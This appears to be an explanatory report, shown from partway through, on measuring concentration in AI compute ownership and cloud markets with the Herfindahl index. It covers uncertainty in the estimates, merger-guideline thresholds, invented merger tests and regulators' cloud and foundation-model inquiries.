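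If an analyst estimates shares from a random survey of which models people use, chance makes the measured shares more uneven than the true ones. The measured HHI is then too high on average, so the variances of the shares should be subtracted from it. Epoch AI's intervals instead describe where the true value might lie, so their variances should be added.

### A Monte Carlo recipe

The formula gives only an average. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many possible values for the uncertain inputs, also shows how much the index could vary and how often each company has the largest share.

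1. Turn each interval into a distribution. For a lognormal with 5th percentile $L$ and 95th percentile $U$, the standard deviation of the logarithm is $\ln(U/L)/3.29$, or about 0.28 for DeepMind.
2. Draw an amount of compute for each developer. If several estimates depend on the same unknown, such as the time it takes to install chips, draw that unknown once and use it for all of them.
3. Add the amounts and divide each by the total. The shares then sum to 100% in every draw, which drawing the shares themselves would not guarantee.
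4. Square and add the shares, and record the HHI and the leader.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. Report the mean HHI, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the fraction of draws in which each developer leads.

Epoch AI publishes the code for its models, so an analyst can use the models' draws instead of fitting a curve to the intervals. The draws are a better choice for OpenAI's share, whose distribution is lopsided because Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's published power figures include cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had considerably fewer chips.

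### One developer's interval

DeepMind has the widest interval in absolute terms. In the table, its compute ranges from one end of that interval to the other, while the other four developers stay at their medians.

| DeepMind's compute (million H100e) | DeepMind's share | OpenAI's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.008 (low end) | 18.2% | 31.4% | 2,219 |
| 1.282 (lowest HHI) | 22.0% | 29.9% | 2,200 |
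| 1.583 (median) | 25.8% | 28.4% | 2,219 |
| 1.743 (level with OpenAI) | 27.7% | 27.7% | 2,242 |
| 2.549 (high end) | 35.9% | 24.6% | 2,449 |

The low end gives almost exactly the same index as the median, although DeepMind has 575,000 fewer H100e. Extra compute for one developer raises its own share and lowers everyone else's, and these changes pull the index in opposite directions. If $x_i$ is a developer's compute and $T$ is the total, the net effect is:

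$$\frac{\partial HHI}{\partial x_i} = \frac{200}{T}\left(s_i - \frac{HHI}{100}\right)$$

As the developer's compute estimate increases, the index falls while the developer's percentage share is below HHI/100, here about 22%, and rises after that. DeepMind's low and median estimates happen to lie at similar distances on either side of the minimum. The index also barely reflects a change of leader, since it is only 23 points above its starting value when DeepMind's share equals OpenAI's.

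Errors don't cancel like this when shares are measured against world compute. With the world total fixed at 16 million H100e, the five developers add about 267 points to the Herfindahl index at the low end of DeepMind's range and 481 at the high end.

Based on the ranges in Epoch AI's model, about 63% of the variance in DeepMind's estimate (on a log scale) comes from not knowing what fraction of Google's running chips DeepMind uses. Another 25% comes from the installation delay and 12% from the size of Google's fleet. More data on chip deliveries would therefore do little to narrow DeepMind's interval, but Google could remove most of the uncertainty by disclosing the fraction DeepMind uses.

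### Correlated errors and rankings

A ranking can be certain even when the intervals overlap. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 16 million chips, of which company A bought 20% and company B bought 15%. A has 2.0 to 3.2 million chips and B has 1.5 to 2.4 million. These intervals overlap, but A has a third more chips than B whatever the total. Epoch AI warns readers of its ownership data about this, because its intervals for Nvidia chips combine uncertainty about the total with uncertainty about each buyer's share.

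An error that affects every holder in the same proportion cancels out when you convert amounts to shares. An error in Nvidia's total doesn't cancel completely, because most of Google's compute is in its own TPUs. If Nvidia has sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Google's calculated share is too high.

Other errors push companies' estimates in opposite directions. DeepMind can't use a chip that Google rents to Anthropic, so if the estimate for one is too low, the estimate for the other may be too high. Nvidia's statements about its largest customers limit their combined purchases, so if Amazon bought less than estimated, the others probably bought more. Drawing each company's estimate independently would therefore understate the uncertainty in the difference between two companies.

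Independent draws can also leave out useful evidence. They would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI about 8% of the time, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. There is no comparable evidence for ranking OpenAI and DeepMind, and independent draws put DeepMind ahead nearly 40% of the time.

### Chips sold, running and retired

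Some errors come from what the data count, so averaging won't remove them. For example, roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. There is little evidence on this delay. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 that it happened "within weeks", but overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months early that year.

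Using one typical delay for every chip can also give a misleading count of running chips. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. If sales had tripled the stock to 20 million during that year, about 11 million would be running. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give only 6.7 million.

Delays that differ between owners can change the index substantially. If Google had all 5 million of its H100e running while everyone else's chips took three months to install, its share would be 29.4% instead of 25%. The lower bound for the ownership index would rise from 1,258 to about 1,426.

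Retired chips are a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI counts the chips owners have acquired since 2022, so its totals can include chips that no longer run. But chips from before 2025 make up only about a third of the stock. If a tenth of those had been retired, the world total would be about 3% too high, and shares would change little unless one owner had retired far more than the others.

Joint ownership also has little effect so far. Treating Colossus 2, which xAI owns jointly with outside investors, as unrelated to Colossus 1 would lower the ownership index by about 4 points. Meta's Hyperion, another joint venture, may change that. Epoch AI expects it to reach 3.7 million H100e by 2028, more than Microsoft owned in total at the end of 2025.

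### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest gap in the data for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate smuggled compute at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000.

The first estimate uses evidence from outside China, namely allegations that companies diverted almost 300,000 H100e of chips from legal supply chains. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have not settled most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But most smuggling probably goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter has been discovered, and its median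 estimate using this method is 530,000 H100e.

The second method starts inside China, multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells, then adding an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips themselves. Journalists' reports suggest there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of 700,000.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their draws, which gives a narrower range than either has alone. Both use some of the same cases, so their errors may offset each other less than this method implies, and the true range is probably wider.

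Direct evidence covers only a small part of the total. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors said a fake property company had helped send 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. Epoch AI counts these chips as 126 H100e. Customs records point to much larger flows. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

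The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to someone. Counting them as Chinese moves them out of the unattributed category and raises Chinese customers' share from 5.5% to between 7% and 13.5%. In an index that assigns compute to its owner's country, China's contribution rises from 30 points to between 48 and 182. The seven named American companies, counted together, contribute at least 6,162 points, so even the high estimate adds less than 3% to the index. China's share is a better measure of its capacity, and it more than doubles under the high estimate.

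### How quickly shares go out of date

If the world's stock of compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year and an owner buys nothing, its share after $t$ years is:

$$s(t) = s(0) \times g^{-t}$$

If the stock of compute triples every year, an owner that starts with 25% and buys nothing more would have 19% after three months and 14% after six. Its contribution to the HHI would fall from 625 points to 361 and then 208. Real owners keep buying, but in large batches and at different times. By Epoch AI's estimates, a different site became the world's largest AI data center six times between June 2025 and May 2026.

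All the shares in an index should describe the same date. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e left for its own use in mid-2026. Combining that figure with the other four developers' totals for December 2025 would lower the HHI from 2,219 to about 2,096, but this would not be evidence that concentration fell, because the other developers were growing too.

Labels and the figures beside them can also refer to different dates. The same data center records list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, although Anthropic did not rent it until May 2026. The field evidently shows the current user, so an analyst who built a historical index from it would credit Anthropic with chips that xAI was using.

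### Three figures for one share

In April 2026, readers could find three different figures for the share of AI compute that the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. Network World, citing Epoch AI, reported more than 60% on 10 April. An Epoch AI newsletter put the share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's current figures are 71% for the end of 2025 and 63% for the start of 2024.

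The shares rose because Epoch AI corrected its double-counting of Oracle's chips, not because the companies had bought more. The double-counting had inflated the world total by about 5%, according to the changelog for 15 April. Dividing the current figures by 1.05 gives 67.6% and 60%, which match the newsletter. "More than 60%" is also true of 67.6%, so there was probably only one revision, from about 68% to 71%.

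Correcting the total changes the HHI by about twice the percentage that it changes each share, because the index squares the shares. With the old total of 21 million H100e, the seven named companies would contribute about 1,141 points instead of 1,258. A reader comparing the two versions could mistake the correction for a 10% rise in concentration.

The revision is hard to see from the articles alone. Epoch AI's launch announcement is still dated 6 April but now gives the share as "over 70%", so someone apparently updated the text after the correction. Smaller discrepancies may not appear in a changelog. Epoch AI's announcement of its data on chip users gives SpaceXAI 615,000 H100e and the documentation gives 635,000, but the changelog lists only the initial release. Using the higher figure would lower the five-developer HHI by about 8 points.

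### What a published index should state

- The holders and the unit, and whether the shares are of chips sold, chips running or chips in use.
- The date that all the shares describe, and the version of the data.
- The world total, with the assumed installation delay and the treatment of unnamed owners.
- Where smuggled, jointly owned and retired chips are counted.
- The range of the index as well as its central value, and which errors the simulation treats as shared.
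- The leader's share, and the probability that another company is really ahead.
- Every correction to earlier figures, with the old values still available.

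## Reading the number against merger thresholds

People often judge a Herfindahl index by comparing it with the thresholds competition authorities use to screen mergers. Those thresholds differ between countries and have changed over time. Most also depend on both the index after a merger and how much the merger raises it, so an index of 1,258 or 2,219 is only one of the two figures needed to apply them.

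### The thresholds in December 2026

In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use merger guidelines that they published together in 2023. According to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either of these is true:

- the HHI after the merger is above 1,800
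- the merged company's share is above 30%

The companies can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors would soon enter. The agencies normally have to persuade a court before they can block a deal, and the guidelines don't bind judges. But courts have cited the guidelines most prominently for this presumption, which lawyers call the structural presumption, according to the law firm Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025).

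The Biden administration wrote these guidelines, and the Trump administration kept them, as both agencies told their staff in February 2025. The think tank ITIF criticised that decision in *The Merger Guidelines Memoranda* (2025), arguing that misplaced concerns about rising concentration had shaped the guidelines.

The European Union's thresholds work in the other direction, by marking out mergers that are probably harmless. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines On The Assessment Of Horizontal Mergers Under The EC Council Regulation* (2004), the Commission is unlikely to object to a merger between competitors in any of these cases:

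- the HHI after the merger is below 1,000
- it is between 1,000 and 2,000, and the rise is below 250
- it is above 2,000, and the rise is below 150

A merger outside these limits gets closer scrutiny, but there is no presumption against it. One of the exceptions to the limits covers important innovators whose market shares don't reflect their importance, which could easily include a young AI laboratory.

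The Commission adopted new guidelines on 7 December 2026, but they apply only to mergers that companies notify after 1 January 2027, according to B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026). The new guidelines give more weight to long-term gains in innovation, investment and resilience. The April draft replaced the separate limits for different types of merger with a single set, according to *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft Merger Guidelines*, by the law firm Reed Smith. The 2004 limits therefore still apply to a merger notified in December 2026, but not to one notified in February 2027.

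The United Kingdom has no HHI threshold. Its 2010 guidelines used the same figures as the EU's, but the Competition and Markets Authority dropped them from the version it adopted in 2021, which sets no fixed limit on market shares or the number of remaining competitors.

### Three American editions

The first American guidelines, from 1968, used the CR4 and treated 75% as high. The Department of Justice switched to the HHI in 1982.

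| Guidelines | Highly concentrated | Rise that counts against a merger in such a market | Separate test of market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | above 1,800 | above 100 | a leader with at least 35%, about twice the runner-up's share, buys a company with at least 1% |
| 2010 | above 2,500 | above 200 | none |
| 2023 | above 1,800 | above 100 | the merged company has more than 30% |

Under the 1982 merger guidelines, the government was likely to challenge mergers above the top concentration threshold, and a 1992 revision replaced this with a presumption that such mergers were likely to harm competition. The agencies raised the thresholds in 2010 because they had rarely challenged mergers near the old ones. In 2023 they returned to the old thresholds, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. They cited experience and evidence gathered since 2010 but didn't publish it, and studies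 of past mergers are not precise enough to show that a Herfindahl threshold of 1,800 is better than one of 2,500.

The 30% test comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision that blocked a merger of two Philadelphia banks, which together would have had at least 30% of the local market. That merger would have raised the HHI by roughly 600 points, so applying the test to a rise of just over 100 extends the precedent to a much smaller increase in concentration.

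The 1982 guidelines also related the new index to the old one, with an HHI of 1,800 roughly equivalent to a CR4 of 70%. The match is loose, since the four largest owners of AI compute hold 66% but the ownership HHI is only about 1,260 to 1,350.

### The rise from a merger

A merger between companies with shares $a$ and $b$ raises the HHI by $2ab$. Grouping the two companies by country raises it by the same amount.

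A merger of two equal-sized companies therefore crosses the 100-point line if each has more than about 7.1% of the market, and reaches the 200-point line if each has 10%. A large company can cross the 100-point line by buying a very small one. If a company with 28.5% bought one with 2%, the index would rise by 114 points and the merged company would have 30.5%, which is enough for the American presumption even if every other company in the market were tiny.

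The formula for the rise in the Herfindahl index after a merger uses only the two merging companies' shares. This helps with AI compute, where many owners are unknown, because the rise doesn't depend on how those owners divide their part of the total. An error in the total still matters, because it changes both shares.

### Margins and collusion

Economists expect higher prices in concentrated markets for two main reasons. Either companies limit their own output because each has a large share, or they find it easier to collude.

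The Cournot model formalises the limits on output. When company $i$ sells one more unit, it earns the price $P$ and pays the unit cost $c_i$, but it also pushes down the price of everything else it sells. The bigger its share, the more that costs. It stops expanding when:

$$\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{s_i}{100\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand. Weighting each company's margin by its share and adding them up gives the model's link between profit and the index:

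$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i}{100} \cdot \frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{HHI}{10{,}000\,\varepsilon}$$

With an elasticity of 2, the average margin is 9% at an HHI of 1,800 and 12.5% at 2,500, and each additional 100 points adds half a percentage point. Because the relationship is linear, the model can justify concern about concentration but gives no basis for setting a threshold at 1,800 or any other level.

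*Merger Law* (Hovenkamp, 2026) connects the Philadelphia decision to the "Harvard School" of antitrust economics, which relied mainly on Cournot models and emphasized the power of large firms.

In "A Theory of Oligopoly" (1964), George Stigler of the University of Chicago started from a problem with collusion: every member of a price-fixing agreement can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. The others have to detect this from their own sales. If there are three sellers and one cheats, the other two lose many customers and will suspect the reason. If there are thirty, each of the others loses only a few, which could easily be chance. Agreements should therefore last longer when there are few sellers.

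Stigler's theory is more compatible with a cut-off, because a collusive agreement either holds or collapses. Stigler found no relationship between concentration and profits when the HHI was below 2,500 or the CR4 below about 80%, but his sample of industries was far too small to settle where a legal threshold belongs. Collusion may also be difficult in AI compute, since developers buy it in a few enormous contracts and a seller that secretly undercuts the others can win billions of dollars of business at once.

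### Level or rise

Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston concluded in "Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers" (2022) that an authority screening mergers for unilateral price effects, meaning price rises that need no collusion, should look at the rise in the HHI and ignore its level.

The Cournot model shows why. Suppose two companies with equal shares and the same unit cost $c$ merge, and their combined cost falls by just enough to keep the price at $P$. At that price, the merged company sells as much as the two did before, so it has twice the share of either. A Cournot company's margin is proportional to its share, so its margin must double too. With the price fixed, that can happen only if its unit cost falls by the whole of the old margin, $P - c$. If $m = s/(100\varepsilon)$ is the old margin as a fraction of the price, the necessary fall as a fraction of the old cost is:

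$$\frac{P - c}{c} = \frac{m}{1 - m}$$

| Share of each company | Rise in HHI | Fall in cost needed to keep the price unchanged (elasticity of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 100 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 200 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 800 | 11.1% |

The answer is the same whether the rest of the market belongs to one large company or to a hundred small ones. Nocke and Whinston found similar results in other models of competition and in simulated mergers of American brewers. They also argued that the 2010 thresholds, then in force, could let harmful mergers through. Their work supports the 2023 guidelines' lower threshold for the rise in the index, but not their return to 1,800 as the threshold for its level.

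The finding doesn't cover collusion, and Stigler's argument makes the level of the HHI relevant there. An authority that fears tacit cooperation between a few AI companies therefore has a reason to keep testing both the level and the change, while one that mainly fears a merged company raising its own prices has little reason to consider the level.

### Doubts about the index as a guide to market power

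Concentration can result from competition as well as weaken it. Suppose the price of a product is $100 minus $1 for every unit sold, and two Cournot companies each have a unit cost of $40. Each sells 20 units at $60, and the HHI is 5,000. If one company cuts its unit cost to $25, it sells 30 units, its rival sells 15, and the price falls to $55. The HHI rises to 5,556 although every customer is better off.

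Chad Syverson argued in "Macroeconomics and Market Power" (2019) that concentration is worse than a noisy measure of market power. It can rise when market power rises or when it falls, so without other evidence nobody knows which way to read the index. In AI, the effect on the HHI can be the same whether a developer gains share through a better training method or by locking up the supply of chips.

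The index also doesn't measure how closely two products compete. If company A has 20% of a market and company B has 10%, their merger adds 400 points however similar their products are. If the customers who left A chose among its rivals in proportion to their size, one in eight would go to B. If B sells the closest substitute, half might, and the merged company would keep four times as many of the customers who left A because of a price increase.

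Most economists who share these doubts still accept the HHI as a quick way to decide which mergers need a closer look. They object to using it to measure market power, as people writing about AI tend to do.

### Testing invented mergers

The shares of compute owned and compute used from earlier sections are enough to run the American merger tests. However, no authority has accepted total compute owned or total compute used as a market, and a real case would begin with customers' ability to switch.

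| Invented merger | Total used for shares | Merged share | Rise | HHI after | 2010 presumption | 2023 presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Oracle | compute owned | 22.5% | 187 | 1,445–1,540 | no | no |
| Google and Oracle | compute owned | 30.5% | 275 | 1,533–1,628 | no | yes, by share |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | five US developers | 29.5% | 390 | 2,609 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | the five plus Chinese developers | 26.5% | 316 | about 2,120–2,210 | no | yes |
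| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | world compute | 11.3% | 57 | at least 382 | no | no |

A merger of Microsoft and Oracle would not trigger the presumption in either edition. The market's classification under the 2010 guidelines depends on who owns the unattributed compute. The resulting HHI is 1,445 (unconcentrated) if that compute belongs to many tiny owners and 1,540 (moderately concentrated) if it belongs to the largest plausible owners. The 1982 guidelines were the strictest of the three for this merger, since they made a challenge more likely than not whenever a merger raised the HHI by more than 100 points and left it between 1,000 and 1,800.

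A merger of Google and Oracle would leave the HHI below 1,800, but the combined share would exceed the 30% threshold by half a percentage point. Using Epoch AI's uncorrected world total of 21 million H100e, the combined share would have been 29% and the presumption would not apply. The EU's 2004 limits also separate the two Oracle deals, because an HHI increase of 187 is inside the safe harbour for this range and an increase of 275 is outside it.

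Anthropic and SpaceXAI would together have slightly more compute than OpenAI. If only the five developers are counted, their merger would fail the HHI test in every edition of the US merger guidelines. But counting only five developers is enough to put the market in the top band of the 2023 guidelines. Adding the rough estimate for Chinese developers removes the presumption against the merger under the 2010 guidelines but not under the 2023 ones. Measured against all the AI compute in the world, the merger would add only 57 points to the HHI and pass under every set of guidelines.

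### A "moderately concentrated" market for model services

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates the HHI of the market for paid model services. The index fell by 54.2% in three years, and Du reports that this moved the market from "highly concentrated" to "moderately concentrated" under the American antitrust agencies' thresholds.

| Quarter | HHI | Label under the 2010 levels | Label under the 2023 levels |
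|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 4,558 | high | high |
| Q1 2024 | 3,215 | high | high |
| Q3 2024 | 2,650 | high | high |
| Q1 2025 | 2,290 | moderate | high |
| Q1 2026 | 2,086 | moderate | high |

Du used the 2010 merger thresholds in March 2026, more than two years after the agencies replaced them. Under the current thresholds, the market was highly concentrated throughout. Concentration still fell substantially, with the effective number of providers rising from 2.2 to 4.8.

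The data behind it are weaker than the precise figures suggest. Du had no data on sales volume and estimated market shares from proxies that the paper doesn't identify. The paper gives shares for only two companies, OpenAI, which fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek, which rose from nothing to 13%.

The fall in OpenAI's share from 65% to 34% lowers the index by 65² − 34², or 3,069 points, which is more than the total fall of 2,472. The other providers' combined contribution therefore rose by about 600 points, so the downward trend depends on two unsourced estimates of OpenAI's share.

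The published figures are consistent only if the market is defined narrowly. Du puts the CR4 at 81% in early 2026. With OpenAI at 34% and DeepSeek at 13%, an HHI of 2,086 implies that about six companies have more than 90% of the market, although Du describes dozens of providers. Akimitsu's index for usage on OpenRouter was much lower, at 1,149, but it leaves out developers' direct sales, so both results can be right.

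The current label would still apply even if the estimate of OpenAI's share were fairly far off. With the other providers' relative sizes unchanged, the HHI would drop under 1,800 only if OpenAI's share were below about 24%, and would return to the 2010 edition's top band only if that share were above about 42%.

Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. The paper's price data support this better for cheap models than for expensive ones. Prices in the cheapest tier halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices did not fall steadily. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o, in a quarter when Du's index had fallen to 2,290. That price doesn't prove market power, because GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model and probably cost a lot to run.

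## What competition authorities have found in cloud and foundation-model markets

Competition authorities can investigate markets where no companies are merging and merger thresholds therefore don't apply. Most of their findings about AI come from these inquiries, which have covered cloud services and foundation models. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, trained broadly enough that other companies can adapt it to many tasks. Authorities can collect revenue figures and publish market shares for cloud services, but they usually do neither for foundation models.

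### Official shares of the cloud market

The UK has conducted the most detailed inquiry. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began a study of cloud services in October 2022 and referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a year later. The CMA published its final decision on 31 July 2025, according to the case timetable in its *Cloud services market investigation*.

The summary of that decision, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), describes two markets. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of processing, storage and networking. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds tools for building and running applications. Both markets cover the UK and the European Economic Area and include only services that companies sell to customers, so they leave out the chips that Google and Meta use for their own products.

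Ofcom measured market shares in its earlier study by asking 11 companies for their revenue from each cloud service. It counted all revenue from customers with a British billing address, wherever the servers were. Some companies couldn't break down their revenue as Ofcom wanted, so even official shares involve some estimation.

The table compares published shares from three countries' authorities. The last column is calculated from those shares.

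| Authority and market | Year | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Microsoft | Google | Implied HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA: IaaS, UK and EEA | 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 1,825 to 3,400 |
| CMA: PaaS, UK and EEA | 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% | 525 to 1,800 |
| French authority: IaaS and PaaS, France | 2021 | 46% | 17% | not given | at least 2,405 |
| Korean authority: cloud, Korea | 2021 | 62% | 12% | not given | at least 3,988 |

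The CMA gives market shares as ranges because exact shares would reveal confidential revenue, but the ranges still bound the index. For IaaS, the minimum is 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, which assumes that every other provider is tiny. The maximum is 3,400, which assumes that the two leaders have 40% each, Google has 10% and a single rival has the last 10%. Even the minimum is just above the level that the US agencies call highly concentrated, and well above the 1,410 that Akimitsu calculated for cloud revenue worldwide.

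The CMA's summary describes PaaS as "also concentrated", although the index does not exceed the American level anywhere in its possible range. The shares alone are weak support for that description. A better reason is that many PaaS suppliers depend on IaaS, while a PaaS index is calculated as if they were independent competitors, regardless of who provides their servers.

The official figures also changed during the inquiry. The CMA's provisional report, *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025), published in January, gave AWS 40–50% of IaaS and Microsoft 30–40%, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). On those figures, the two companies would have contributed at least 2,500 points to the HHI, compared with 1,800 in the final decision. Part of the difference may come from newer data, because AWS's share had been falling and Microsoft's rising since 2020.

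### Beyond market shares

The CMA considered both market shares and whether customers could switch provider before concluding that competition was weak. It found that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year. Many large customers use more than one cloud, but they still spend most of their money with one.

Some obstacles to switching cloud providers are technical. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a customer that moves may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Other obstacles are commercial, especially egress fees, which providers charge for transferring data out of their clouds. These fees matter most to small customers and to those that store a lot of data. They also give rivals less reason to compete for each other's customers.

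Microsoft has another advantage, because many companies that rent servers also need its software. The CMA found that AWS and Google can pay Microsoft more for some of these products than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. This makes the same software more expensive to run on a rival's cloud. An index of cloud revenue would reflect any customers Microsoft gained this way, but not why it gained them.

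The CMA also found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. Such returns are more direct evidence of market power than a high market share, although measuring them depends on how accountants value data centers and other assets. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above a competitive level, British customers would pay about £500 million more a year, on spending of £10.5 billion.

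The CMA did not uphold every complaint. It decided that rivals could profitably match the discounts that providers offer to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. It also found that cloud credits, which give new customers free use for a time, were not yet harming competition.

The CMA concluded that accelerated compute, the rental of servers with AI chips, is not a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure and that its few customers are mainly AI developers. The 30–40% shares are therefore weak evidence of who controls AI compute. Google, for example, has no more than 10% of the IaaS market as the CMA defines it but about 25% of the world's AI compute by ownership.

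### A recommendation and a voluntary alternative

The CMA's inquiry group recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud. A law that took effect in 2025 lets the CMA give this status to a company with substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, then impose rules on its conduct. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* describes the two companies' objections to the group's decision.

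The board chose a different course on 25 March 2026, with its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, recusing himself. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists steps that the two companies had taken or promised:

- removing egress fees for customers that switch provider, for at least 180 days
- lowering the fees for customers that use several clouds at once
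- connecting their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's
- giving customers and competitors a way to request technical information

Tech Policy Press reports that these promises are not binding and that smaller providers complain that public contracts favour the largest companies. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes calls the decision a surprise and questions whether the CMA is making enough use of its new powers. The CMA responds that negotiation can bring results sooner and that it can still open a formal case if the steps don't work.

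However, the CMA had seen no material progress on Microsoft's software licences, and it opened an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May. It proposed to designate Microsoft on 16 October, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The law normally allows nine months for an investigation, so a final decision is due in February 2027. The CMA has also published a roadmap of the areas where it might intervene after a designation, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*.

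The same October update concluded that AWS and Microsoft could do more to help cloud customers. On 19 November, the CMA began collecting evidence on two technical obstacles: the systems that control who can access a company's cloud, and Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many machines. By December 2026, the CMA had not opened an SMS investigation into either company's cloud services.

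### The European Commission's cloud investigations

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes obligations on "gatekeepers", companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. A company normally qualifies if it is large enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU. Those user thresholds suit social networks better than cloud services, because people who use a bank's app have no account with the cloud company that hosts it.

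The Commission can also designate a company that doesn't meet the thresholds. On 18 November 2025, it opened two investigations into whether to do this for AWS and for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). A third examines whether the DMA's obligations, written mainly for consumer platforms, can deal with unfair practices in cloud. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a later general review of the DMA left cloud to these three investigations and found no need to revise the law for now.

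In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be subject to the Digital Markets Act (DMA). *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) ranks AWS first and Azure second in the EU but gives no percentage shares or HHI. The Commission based its view on the two companies' revenue, investment and established customers, the cost of switching away from them, and how long they have led the market.

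The Commission and the CMA differ on how much AI affects customers' choice of cloud provider. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited part, though it expected this to change. Less than a year later, the Commission called AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Customers' priorities may have changed that quickly, but the Commission's finding is preliminary and its announcement doesn't include the supporting evidence.

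Microsoft and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, have both criticized Google's absence from the proposal. TechSpot reports that Microsoft accused the Commission of overlooking the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini, while Amazon argued that the DMA's burdens could make Europe less competitive. The Open Markets Institute welcomed the proposal but wants a further investigation of Google Cloud. It concedes that Google has a smaller share, but argues that its cloud strengthens its position in AI, search and video. A Herfindahl index for cloud revenue would not capture any such advantage, because Google's 5–10% share adds at most 100 points regardless of its other businesses.

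Foo reported for Reuters that designation would limit how far AWS and Azure could favour their own services, and would require them to work with rivals' products and let customers move their data. The companies would have six months to comply. Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, wrote that the Commission planned to finish in November. But it had not announced a decision by 6 December, when Pritchard (2026) wrote in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect the designations.

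### Cloud credits in France and market shares in Korea

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on cloud computing in June 2023. It found that AWS, Microsoft and Google had captured 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud infrastructure and applications in 2021.

The Autorité was more worried than the CMA about cloud credits, because start-ups that build their software on one company's free service may be unable to leave once they have to pay. It also criticised egress fees. A 2024 French law restricts both, limiting credits to a year.

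The Korea Fair Trade Commission's 2022 study found that AWS's share in Korea fell from about 78% in 2019 to 62% in 2021, which reduced its contribution to the HHI from about 6,100 points to 3,800. Concentration was falling quickly but was still above any level consistent with the CMA's ranges. The study nonetheless raised concerns about switching, much as the British and French inquiries did.

### What the authorities say about foundation models

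The CMA's first report on foundation models, published in September 2023, described a chain that runs from inputs (computing power, data, skilled staff and money) through model development to the products people use. It did not define a market in the legal sense. It counted about 160 models and concluded that the market could develop well or badly, depending largely on whether developers could keep getting the inputs they needed.

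By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. An update identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It described three risks:

- Companies that control important inputs could restrict access to them.
- Companies with many existing users could steer those users towards their own AI products.
- Partnerships could strengthen companies that were already powerful.

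Like the network of business ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, this count ignores deal size, so it is better evidence of how widely the six companies were involved than of how much they controlled.

The CMA proposed principles for the industry, such as access to inputs and fair dealing, but no binding remedies for foundation models. It has since used its other powers in related markets. When it gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025, it included AI-written answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant.

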